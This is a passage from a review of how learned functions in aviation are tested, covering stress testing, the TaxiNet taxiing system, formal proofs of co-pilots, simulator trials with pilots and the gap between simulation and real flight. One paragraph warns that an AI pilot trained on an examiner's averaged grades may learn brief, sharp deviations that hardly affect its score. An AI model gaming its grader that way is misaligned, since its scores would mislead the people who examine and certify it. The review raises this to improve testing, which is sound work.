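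In this example, the single failure without low sun accounts for more than four-fifths of the estimate. If it had not happened to occur, the estimate would have been about six times lower. Testers who concentrate too heavily on known dangers can therefore get an unreliable estimate even from many runs.

The real probabilities also have to be right, and they are harder to estimate for pilot behavior than for sunlight. If testers assume that pilots are reading a chart on 1% of approaches when the true figure is 5%, they underestimate the contribution of those approaches to the failure rate fivefold, and more runs will not correct the error. Adaptive stress testing needs the same probabilities to rank the failures it finds, but it does not give an overall failure rate, which Lee and colleagues left to later work.

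### Boeing's taxiing system

Directed tests can help engineers repair a learned function as well as find its faults. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller steers. Boeing did not tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where the network was weak.

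The researchers used VerifAI, a set of tools that generates tests, runs them in a simulator and analyses the results. They described the tests in Scenic, a programming language that defines a scene as a set of probabilities. Their program chose a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types and an amount of rain. It placed the aircraft up to 2,000 metres along the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The flight simulator X-Plane then generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's movement for 30 seconds. To pass, TaxiNet had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there.

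Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1% of runs. By plotting the results against each condition, the researchers found three main causes:

- In the early morning, the light was too dim.
- About 1,450 metres along, another runway crossed the first and hid its markings.
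- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture.

The researchers confirmed the third cause by switching off shadows in the simulator, after which the afternoon's erratic results disappeared. They also reran failed cases using the true position instead of the network's estimate. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the steering controller did not cause the failures.

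The researchers next retrained the network on simulated images, keeping the training set the same size, and repeated the tests.

| Source of training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Drawn at random from the scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Spread evenly over the scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted towards the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

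The last version did better at the intersection, although it still typically strayed several metres there. It did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Further training with extra intersection images reduced one version's overall success rate from 82% to 73%. A failure rate of 14% would be unacceptable in service, but TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

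VerifAI can also learn where failures are concentrated. Its cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts sampling towards the conditions that have produced the worst results. After about 1,200 runs, starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres made up about 79% of the samples, compared with 10% in the original scenario. Fremont and colleagues used this method to generate training images. To estimate the original scenario's failure rate from such samples, each failure would need a position weight, which is its starting range's share of the original scenario divided by that range's share of the samples. A failure between 1,400 and 1,600 metres would have a weight of 0.10/0.79, or about 0.13. Most of the runway, which made up 70% of the original scenario, received about 1% of the samples, so a failure there would have a weight of about 70.

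No pilot, real or simulated, took part in the TaxiNet tests. To add a simulated pilot, testers would have to specify where the pilot looks, how large an error must be before the pilot notices it, how long the pilot takes to respond and how the pilot takes over the steering. They would also need a requirement for the pilot and the system together, such as never leaving the runway. The pilot model would have to account for visual conditions, because dim light and hidden markings could mislead the pilot as well as the network, though a shadow probably wouldn't mislead the pilot.

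Tests with real pilots would need a different plan. More than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds take over 33 hours, and a pilot who saw the system fail in almost half of them would soon stop trusting it. Testers could let the computer choose a few informative failures and hide them among good runs. They would also need suitable equipment. *AIRHILT* (2025) presents a testbed for systems that detect traffic conflicts, and calls for simulated workstations for both pilots and controllers so that their behaviour affects how events unfold.

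### Proof instead of search

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. Formal proof can rule out failures in every case its model covers, and if a property is false, the software often produces a counterexample. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes such a check on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an approaching one at the minimum distance. The check included no pilot, and Cofer considered networks that process images still too complex for this kind of assurance.

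In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues included the pilot in the model. They used Soar, the cognitive architecture described earlier, to build an automated co-pilot for an air taxi, and tested it in X-Plane. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the satellite positioning. The co-pilot detects that the satellite position differs from those given by a laser sensor and an inertial sensor, and alerts the pilot, who accepts or rejects the warning. In the other scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and abandons the landing, and the co-pilot suggests alternatives.

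The researchers first wrote a contract for each member of the team, stating what that member guarantees to do. The pilot's contract included answering every alert about an unreliable sensor by agreeing or disagreeing. Software then used these contracts to prove nine properties of the whole team. One was that the co-pilot does not change the sensor in use if the pilot disagrees with the alert. Another was that the pilot responds to alerts, which the pilot's contract had already assumed.

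The researchers also had to show that the co-pilot they had built behaved as required. They wrote a program to translate its Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker (a tool that explores a model's possible behaviour). They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the abandoned landing.

The work uncovered nine errors, five of them in the co-pilot's design. For instance, the co-pilot did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. Two errors were in the translation, and at one point a wrongly declared variable caused the checker to report false properties as proved. The other two were in the requirements for the co-pilot and the pilot. The two parts of the proof also did not fit together exactly, partly because the team model included a "recommended sensor" and the finished co-pilot did not.

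*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to a co-pilot that, unlike the frozen functions in most of the earlier examples, learns which alerts a pilot wants. The co-pilot never sounds an alert for normal sensor errors and always sounds one for errors in the safety-critical range. For errors between these ranges, it learns from feedback, gaining a point when its choice matches the pilot's preference and losing one when it does not.

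The proof covered the exchange of alerts and answers, but not the learning. The researchers also removed the assumption that the pilot answers alerts. When the simulated pilot failed to answer one, the model broke two requirements, the requirement to answer and another on when the aircraft may keep using an unreliable sensor. In the two-step counterexample to the second requirement, the co-pilot reported a bad sensor, the pilot did not respond, and the aircraft kept using that sensor although a reliable one was available. The design therefore allows the co-pilot to switch sensors itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold.

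Neither study reports a trial with real pilots, and the learning experiments used scripted pilot answers, so the studies do not show whether pilots behave as the proofs assume.

### Searches that vary human behaviour

Newer search methods also vary what people do. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents SaFUZZ, which tests small drones by varying when the operator switches mode, the throttle position, and conditions such as wind. This is a form of fuzz testing, in which a computer tries many partly random inputs. *HIFuzz* (2023) had already applied fuzz testing to interactions between people and drones.

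SaFUZZ showed that the same command could be safe or unsafe depending on its timing. The researchers simulated an operator who switched a drone to a manual position-holding mode during take-off, with 20 runs for each range of delays. The drone failed every time if the switch came within the first second, in 65% of runs if it came after one to five seconds, and never if it came after five to ten. The failures occurred while the drone was still in its standard stabilised mode, before it changed to automatic flight mode. The drone's developers had not known about several of the faults that SaFUZZ found. The researchers also checked the simulated results with real drones.

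A similar test of the landing system could have the pilot press the disconnect button at every stage of a handover, to catch faults that last only a second.

Road-traffic researchers have also automated the choice of human behaviour. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (2025), a search algorithm picks destinations for simulated road users and learns which ones create danger for a self-driving car. It found more critical situations than random sampling did, with about as much variety. But the simulated road users differ only in their destinations, so the method does not cover anyone who is drunk, distracted or panicking.

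Adaptive stress testing has also spread beyond aviation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it for maritime systems, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) recommends it for finding rare, dangerous conditions in spacecraft that adapt to their surroundings. None of these methods searches over an airline pilot's attention or trust.

The algorithm would need little change to vary the pilot's behavior as well. For the landing system, testers could let it choose where the pilot looks, how long the pilot takes to respond and whether the pilot believes the alert, along with the light and the wind. But a search exploits any mistake in the pilot model. If the model overstates the chance that a pilot will read a chart for 40 seconds near the ground, the search will return many accidents in which that happens. Testers should therefore have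 real pilots fly the most plausible failures in a simulator. If the pilots avoid an accident that the model predicted, their recorded responses can help correct the model before the next search.

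## What has been found when people work with learned functions in simulators?

Pilots who try learned assistants in simulators generally like them. There is much less evidence on whether pilots catch an assistant's errors, because researchers rarely plan trials in which the assistant fails. In the trial with the most detailed results, the assistant gave no warning on seven of eight unstable approaches, yet pilots rated their awareness of the situation higher with it than without it.

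### Designing a trial

To find out whether pilots notice when the example landing system drifts sideways without an alert, testers should recruit pilots who resemble the eventual users, including some with little experience, and leave out test pilots and the system's developers. Participants need the training an operator would give them, including the limits of the design domain. With less training, the trial would mostly measure unfamiliarity, and with more it would measure how experts respond. A short knowledge test before the first run shows whether the training worked.

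Pilots must consent to the trial without knowing to expect the failure. Testers can truthfully tell them that the session includes ordinary and difficult approaches with a new system, then explain the hidden failure afterwards. A silent failure can surprise each pilot only once, so the first run with one is the most valuable, and testers should analyse any later ones separately. They should also vary when the failure occurs from pilot to pilot, in case pilots talk to each other. The session should include other events, such as a late change of runway, or pilots will learn to suspect the landing system whenever something odd happens.

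Testers need to compare flights without the system with flights where it works, to measure its everyday benefit, and with flights where it fails, to see whether a failure leaves pilots worse off than having no system. Each pilot can fly both with and without a working system, so that differences between pilots do not affect the comparison. The order has to vary, or practice will favour one condition. For the surprise failure, testers have to compare separate groups. Another group could receive alerts at random moments, to show whether pilots benefit from the information in an alert or from any reminder to pay attention.

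Researchers should also choose their measures before the first run, so that they cannot pick whichever result looks best. *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan* (Buch, 2023) set out the tests for EASA's September 2024 experiments on reduced crews 20 months before they took place. The table gives the usual measures and their weaknesses.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | How it can mislead |
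|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Eye tracking, a spoken remark or the first control movement after the error begins | Pilots who never notice have no time to record, so an average leaves them out |
| Correct action | Whether the pilot corrects, goes around or carries on | The pilot may go around for an unrelated reason |
| Flight-path error | Recorded distance from the centreline and glide path | A gust can hide a mistake or enlarge it |
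| Workload | Ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and so on | Low workload may mean that the pilot has stopped checking |
| Situation awareness | Ratings of what the pilot saw, understood and foresaw, or factual questions with the screens blanked | Pilots cannot rate their awareness of something they missed |
| Trust | Ratings, or how often the pilot follows right and wrong outputs | A high rating may reflect over-reliance |

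The first weakness is that an average detection time leaves out pilots who never notice the drift. If eight of ten pilots notice it after six seconds on average and two never do, the six-second average describes only the eight. Testers should instead report how many pilots noticed in the time available.

### Why ratings of liking and trust do not show safety

Whether a pilot likes or trusts a system doesn't show what the pilot will do when the system is wrong. The pilot may like it because it is convenient and trust it because it has worked so far.

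Suppose the landing system gives wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, and testers compare two displays. Pilots follow 98% of correct guidance and 60% of wrong guidance with display A, and 94% and 15% with display B. Over 100,000 approaches, they follow wrong guidance 60 times with A and 15 times with B, but they reject correct guidance about 2,000 times with A and 6,000 with B. Pilots would probably give A the higher trust rating. B is safer unless the 4,000 extra rejections, some of them go-arounds, do more harm than the 45 errors B prevents.

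The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, monitors conditions along the route and at the destination, and suggests other airports if needed. Ternus (2024) tested it with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, giving separate groups different amounts of explanation. The pilots were willing to use the system and found it easy to use. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) reports that the more transparent of two versions did not necessarily raise overall trust, but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. Researchers who measured only the level of trust might have concluded that the explanations were useless.

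Some projects have relied heavily on opinion. Pilot3 was a European project to build software that offers crews alternative flight paths, weighing several goals at once. Its *Verification and Validation plan* (Kuljanin, Prats and Delgado, 2021) proposed comparing the software's flight paths with ordinary ones and simulating flights as far as the arrival gate. To judge how the tool would benefit users, however, the project planned to show experts demonstrations and results, then collect their answers, largely on six-point scales. Experts can spot a confusing display this way, but their answers do not show how a tired crew would treat a bad suggestion.

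### SafeTeam: an assistant for unstable approaches

The European project SafeTeam tested an assistant that predicts whether an approach will become unstable. By 1,000 feet above the airfield, an aircraft should be on the right path, with flaps and landing gear set, and close to its target speed, which in this trial meant no more than 10 knots above it or 5 below. If the approach did not meet these conditions, the pilot was supposed to go around. The assistant used a network trained on recorded airline flights. It made its prediction four nautical miles from the runway, and if it predicted an unstable approach, a yellow "STABILIZE" message appeared on the main flight display.

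*Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which five pilots from three airlines took part. The results cover 24 approaches to Munich at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the aircraft started lined up with the runway. In another, the controller asked the pilot to hold 150 knots until four miles out. In the third, the controller offered a shortcut that left little distance to slow down in. Each pilot was to fly every level once with the assistant and once without, in random order and on parallel runways, so that the paired approaches were similar but not identical. A radar display helped the person playing the controller give each pilot the same instructions at the same points.

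In its original tests, the network detected 53% of unstable approaches, and 85% of its warnings were correct. Before the trial, the researchers replayed in the simulator 88 unstable approaches flown by another airline, and the network detected only 21 (24%). The simulated aircraft was a Dornier 728, which is smaller than the Airbus A320-family aircraft the network was trained on, and the researchers could not tell whether the aircraft, the airline or the airport caused the drop. They added 8 knots to the speed signal to allow for the Dornier's slower approach, and set the network to warn whenever it estimated that an approach was less than 95% likely to be stable.

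In the trial, eight of the 24 approaches were unstable, seven of them because the aircraft was too fast. The network ran on every approach, including those where pilots could not see its output. It flagged one of the eight unstable approaches and gave one false warning. It rated all 24 approaches at least 94% likely to be stable, so with a slightly lower threshold it would have flagged none.

Pilots nevertheless rated their situation awareness at 9.56 with the assistant and 8.19 without it, on a scale from 1 to 11. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. Pilots also rated their workload higher with the assistant, at 7.85 versus 6.51 out of 20, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

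The network's warning appeared only twice in the trial, so pilots never saw it in at least ten of the twelve assisted approaches in the awareness analysis. Beller and colleagues suggest that even simple feedback may have drawn attention to deviations. Pilots may instead have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well. In that case the higher ratings partly measure reassurance, which was false on the approaches the network missed. We cannot tell from the published counts which explanation is right, because they do not show how many of the seven misses occurred with the assistant on.

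Beller and colleagues conclude that the results support the claim that the assistant improves safety, especially by getting pilots to go around when they should. The evidence is weak. Only one pilot went around, on the approach that the network flagged, and that pilot was already deciding to do so when the warning came. The pilots continued the other seven unstable approaches.

The interviews were more informative. Pilots said a warning at four miles came too late to save a fast approach, and one suggested six miles. The timing supports their view, since on a three-degree path at 150 knots, a warning at four miles comes about 20 seconds before the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet, and one at six miles about 70 seconds before. Pilots also wanted the message to name the problem, such as excess speed. One said a pilot needs about three more seconds to work out what "STABILIZE" refers to, and that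 a false warning could send a busy pilot looking for a nonexistent fault while something else goes wrong. Five pilots are enough to reveal problems like these, but too few to establish how often the problems would matter.

### Other cockpit assistants

HAIKU, another European project, studied assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. One of its cockpit assistants helps a lone pilot recover from being startled. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes startle as a disruption of thinking that usually lasts about 20 seconds. The aircraft in the earlier landing example would descend 70 metres in that time, but it was only 60 metres above the ground when the takeover alert came. *FOCUS* presents an assistant for startled pilots that varies the cockpit lighting to pace their breathing and points out information they may have missed. It could be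 useful in cruise, but a pilot near the ground would have no time for breathing exercises.

DLR has taken part in several similar projects. Its *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) tested a virtual co-pilot and a human co-pilot working remotely. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes AIR-DA, which follows radio calls during taxiing, supports decisions in cruise and helps prepare for arrival. The DARWIN project combined hand-written logic with machine learning to share tasks between a single pilot and a digital co-pilot. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that the team tried the system in a four-seat aeroplane after laboratory tests with pilots.

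Researchers at Stanford and the US Air Force's test pilot school tested an assistant on a tablet computer. According to Stanford University (2026), the assistant searches manuals and checklists and returns guidance within seconds. FlightGlobal reports that the team used a simulator for cascading failures, which were too dangerous to attempt in flight, and then ran other scenarios in a Learjet.

| Assistant | Pilots and setting | What they faced | Reported result |
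|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 5 professional pilots, A320 simulator | Two startling events | Pilots saw it as a valuable addition |
| Virtual and remote co-pilots | 14 airline pilots, DLR simulator | Various demanding situations | "Great potential" to reduce workload |
| AIR-DA | 21 commercial pilots, cockpit simulator | Taxi and take-off, cruise, and arrival, each with and without the assistant | Analysis under way in November 2025 |
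| DARWIN co-pilot | 4 test pilots, four real flights | Acted drowsiness and incapacitation, and a passenger's illness | Lower workload and better awareness, without figures |
| Stanford assistant | 24 test-pilot students, Learjet 25 | Safety scenarios with and without the assistant | Results pending when FlightGlobal reported |

The AIR-DA study has the strongest design in the table for measuring everyday benefit, because every pilot flew each situation with and without the assistant, and eye tracking recorded where they looked. DLR (2025) said its results would show how much such an assistant can help a pilot flying an airliner alone. That depends on whether the assistant made any mistakes during the trial, because one that was always right would look more helpful than it would be in service.

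DLR's *DARWIN* says that the flights confirmed the co-pilot's ability to reduce workload and support single-pilot flying. That claim needs caution because it rests on only four flights with four test pilots, who were acting. A monitor that detects an alert pilot pretending to be drowsy may still miss one who is slowly falling asleep.

### EASA's study of reduced crews

The European study with the greatest effect on policy did not depend on machine learning. It assessed whether having one pilot fly alone for long periods of the cruise while the other sleeps would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed this arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations, and according to EASA they based the proposal on the high levels of automation that airliners already have.

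The experiments took place in an Airbus A350-900 full-flight simulator in Munich. EASA measured workload, situation awareness and decision-making, both in normal flight and when systems failed. For its research into flying with a single pilot for the whole flight, EASA instead drew on the rest of the study, earlier literature and an analysis of commercial flights that already have one pilot.

The study concluded that neither arrangement could yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that this conclusion was based on current cockpit design, and that EASA wants more research and new technology before going further. The finding means that those who want to remove a pilot have not met the burden of proof, but it does not measure how much danger removing one would add.

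For learned functions, the study is most useful as a baseline, because it shows what present automation has not been able to replace and so what a learned assistant would have to add. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, before EASA reconsiders single-pilot operations, it wants cockpits to have systems that manage workload, check the pilot's health and detect security threats, among other things. DARWIN was already building two such systems, which CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN* describes as a monitor for drowsiness, sleep and incapacitation, and another that predicts the pilot's workload along the route.

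These monitors would need testing for their own silent failures. If a monitor fails to detect that a lone pilot has fallen asleep, no one else is in the cockpit to notice the failure. A false alarm could start an emergency landing while a healthy pilot is at the controls. The test pilots acted out drowsiness and incapacitation, but this did not test for either error.

### Examining the function like a trainee

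An examiner can also use a simulator to watch the function at work and grade it like a student. In 2018, Alves and colleagues, whose graded scoring of an automated crew member is described earlier, proposed initial and periodic knowledge checks. For a frozen function, a periodic check makes sense when something around it has changed, such as the camera or the runway markings, or when developers have retrained it.

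The most complete attempt so far comes from air traffic control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the basic course that the British air traffic company NATS gives its trainees under national regulations. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulated exercises in fictional airspace. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator and let developers practise on them, but held back the final examinations.

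Each examination consisted of three half-hour exercises. An instructor watched each one, graded every competency on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports and marked each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors such as attitude and resilience. To see whether instructors could grade machines consistently, they had at least seven instructors mark each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by machines. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was about as good for machines as for people.

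The examination tested two programs, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that the developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon plans flight paths with an optimisation algorithm. Neither learned its behaviour from data, so the study is evidence about the method but not about machine learning.

| Program and date | Safety | Planning | Controlling | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
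| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Both programs failed on safety although they always kept aircraft the required distance apart, so an automatic test that only measured distances would have passed them. Trainees have to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not done this, and one unsafe instruction.

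The written reasons also helped Hawk's developers. After the first examination, the assessor noted three aircraft that had missed their agreed exit heights and plans that seemed too short-sighted. The developers changed the rules, and both faults were gone by August. But the study describes only three final exercises, so Hawk was probably retested on exercises whose reports its developers had read, which would have given it an advantage.

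ILS Stuttgart's *Trusting AI Pilots* describes a University of Stuttgart project that aims to train and examine AI pilots automatically. An electronic instructor demonstrates manoeuvres for the AI to copy, and an electronic examiner grades the results in a commercial flight simulator. The examiner checks safety, steadiness, control movements, how closely the aircraft keeps to its targets, whether it completes the task and how economically it flies. The researchers present the method as an addition to ordinary software assurance and have left open whether it could lead to a licence.

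The electronic examiner also feeds its grades back to the AI for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase its score. This is efficient, but it weakens the examination. If the examiner averages errors over too long a period, for example, the AI may learn to make brief, sharp deviations that hardly affect the average. A separate examiner with different criteria, whose grades are never used in training, would be more likely to detect them.

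### Does a pass mean the same for a machine?

A pilot's examination samples only a small part of the job. Examiners accept this because they know what abilities every human candidate has, and they don't need to test those. A pilot who lands well at three airports can almost certainly recognise a fourth runway with newly painted markings, but a neural network that does equally well at the three may fail at the fourth, or at one of the same three when a shadow crosses the picture. Boeing's experimental taxiing system failed because of such a shadow.

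An undetected weakness in a learned function can also affect more flights than one in a pilot. A pilot's bad habit affects only the flights that pilot makes, and a colleague may correct it. Every aircraft with the same version of a learned function shares its weaknesses, so a weakness at one sun angle can appear across the fleet on the same afternoon.

Machines also have advantages as candidates. A frozen function does not get tired or nervous, a result for one copy applies to all the others, and it can take thousands of different examinations, whereas a human can take only a few. But repeating an identical examination adds almost nothing, so the conditions have to vary, which brings back the problem of choosing scenarios.

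A failed examination is more informative than a pass because it shows that the function lacks something a beginner must have, and the examiner's reasons may show what. A pass shows only that the function can do the listed tasks under the listed conditions, and it shows nothing about the pilot unless the examiner grades the pilot and the function together. Airlines already check how two pilots work as a crew, and an examiner could check a pilot and the landing system in the same way, including at least one approach with wrong guidance.

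### How often a learned function failed silently

Of these trials, only SafeTeam's gives figures on a learned function failing without warning, and those failures were unplanned. There were at most seven, and it is unclear how many happened while a pilot was using the assistant. Most of the other reported challenges, such as a startling event or a sick passenger, came from outside the assistant, so they tested how well it helps when it works properly.

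HAIKU came closest to planning a silent failure, in a study of a control-tower assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) considered what would happen if the link to the controller's screen broke and the screen kept showing an old order. They concluded that controllers must always be able to see whether the connection is working. But they analysed this failure only on paper and reported no measurement of how long a controller would take to notice it. In the first trial of the assistant, some participants had missed the arrows that marked a change of order, even though the system was working.

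In these trials, pilots were willing to work with learned assistants, and trials with as few as five pilots can reveal bad timing or vague messages. The evidence on workload is mixed, since the projects that claim a reduction give no figures and SafeTeam's workload ratings rose slightly. The trials have barely tested whether pilots detect a plausible but wrong output in time.

Adding such a test would take little simulator time. AIR-DA helps pilots with taxi clearances, so testers could have it show each pilot one believable but wrong route, at a different point in each session. With 21 pilots, they would get 21 first responses, and eye-tracking would record who looked at the airport chart before turning.

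## How closely does the simulator match real flight?

Most of the pilots in these trials flew simulators, so the results hold for real flight only if the simulator was realistic in the respects that mattered. In a simulator, the pilot may behave differently, the function may receive different inputs, or the aircraft may respond differently to the controls. Engineers can measure and reduce the last two differences using recordings from real flights. The pilot's behaviour is harder to correct, because pilots in a simulator expect trouble and know they are in no danger.

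### Pilots who expect trouble

In a 2013 study, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots a series of emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists the emergencies as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies resembled their training exercises. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. A test of the example landing system would therefore measure a practised response if the alert always sounded at the same height, after the same build-up.

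*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of expectation more directly. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator. Each then faced an identical stall twice, once with a warning and once without, in an order that varied between pilots. To make the unannounced stall a surprise, the researchers pretended that a new part of the experiment, on spatial disorientation, had begun. Just before the stall, they asked the pilot to read a sickness scale placed low in the cockpit, away from the flight displays.

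| Measure | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began the recovery by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Avoided late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average response time | 2.02 seconds | 4.12 seconds |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

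Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria when surprised and none met more, though all the pilots still recovered safely. Surprise does not explain all of the extra delay, because some of it came from looking away from the displays. On the other hand, these pilots had practised the recovery only minutes earlier, which a pilot on a routine flight would not have done.

A delay of this size could change whether the landing system passes. With an alert at 45 metres, pilots have just under six seconds to respond, so a four-second response is fast enough. If surprise adds 2.1 seconds, as it did on average in the stall experiment, pilots respond after 6.1 seconds and the design fails. The delay may be different for a takeover alert than for a stall, but testers can measure it only if they include pilots who have not been forewarned.

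### Startle, danger and months without incident

Surprise is a mismatch between what a pilot expects and what happens, while startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow sideways drift may surprise a pilot without startling them, and a loud alert near the ground may startle even a pilot who half expected it. Diarra and colleagues report that startle disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten.

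Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. In a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft, 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. While flying, they listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, while surprise had no significant effect of its own.

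A delay of 49 milliseconds is negligible in a landing, but the experiment probably understates the effect of startle. Chen and colleagues think that startle was weaker than in a real emergency because pilots knew there was no threat. They had also told the pilots what startle and surprise mean, so the pilots had reason to expect something unusual. Landman's team used a cover story to surprise pilots, who rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 without a warning and 1.4 with one. But the pilots' anxiety hardly differed between the two stalls, probably because neither put them in real danger.

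Physiological measurements also show a partial match. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review of research on military pilots, reports that real flights caused more anxiety and larger changes in heart-rate variability than matched simulator scenarios. However, levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ significantly between real and simulated combat missions. Another review, *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability*, suggests that simulated flight may take less mental effort because it carries no real risk. Real risk may hurt or help performance. Fear can slow a pilot's thinking, but a pilot with passengers aboard may also check the guidance more carefully and abandon a doubtful approach sooner.

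Long experience without a failure is the hardest condition to recreate. If the landing system gives wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year with it will meet an error about once in five years. A hundred good simulated approaches over a few days can build some trust, but not the habits of several years. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect startling and surprising events to become rarer as automation improves, which would leave pilots with even less experience of them.

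There is little direct evidence on how over-reliance develops over such periods, and the closest evidence is about skills. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014) found that pilots who use automation keep their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but their retention of the cognitive skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. This is worrying for silent failures, where the pilot has to notice and understand the error before skill at the controls can help. Researchers could study over-reliance directly by recording where pilots look on ordinary approaches when a function is new and again a year later.

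### Rendered images and camera images

A simulator renders, or generates by computer, the pictures that a camera would take in flight. A rendered runway may have cleaner markings, sharper edges or clearer air than a real one. Pilots might ignore such differences, but a neural network may depend on them. It may fail because of a rendering flaw that no camera would record, which wastes the developers' time. More dangerously, it may succeed on a clean rendered picture and fail on a real one with glare or dirt on the lens.

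To measure the gap, engineers start with photographs from a real approach and records of the aircraft's position and attitude, the time and the weather. They render the same runway from the same viewpoint in the same conditions. They run the same frozen network on both the photograph and the rendering, and compare its errors pair by pair. The table shows invented results for 1,000 pairs.

| | Fails on the rendered picture | Succeeds on the rendered picture |
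|---|---|---|
| Fails on the photograph | 12 | 18 |
| Succeeds on the photograph | 20 | 950 |

The simulator gives a good estimate of how often the network fails in these conditions, but it does not reliably predict which pictures cause the failures. The network fails on 3.0% of the photographs and 3.2% of the rendered pictures, yet the simulator reproduced only 12 of the 30 real failures. A directed search would make this problem worse, because it would concentrate on the rendered pictures where the network fails, and 20 of those 32 failures do not occur with a real camera.

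Researchers can make part of this comparison with *LARD* (2023), a public collection of runway images. Its training images are all synthetic, but some of its real test photographs show five of the runways in the training images. Researchers can check whether a network trained only on synthetic images of a runway recognises it in a real photograph. However, the collection has only 103 real test photographs, and an exact comparison would also need real and synthetic images with the same viewpoint and light.

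Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, studied how well training on rendered images prepares a network for real ones. The researchers, from Airbus and French research institutions, trained one type of network on different sets of images, then tested each version on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. Scores in the table range from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the network's box fits the runway more closely. CARE is a method that trains the network to represent real and rendered runways similarly.

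| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 rendered, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both sets, with CARE | 67.5 | 43.8 |

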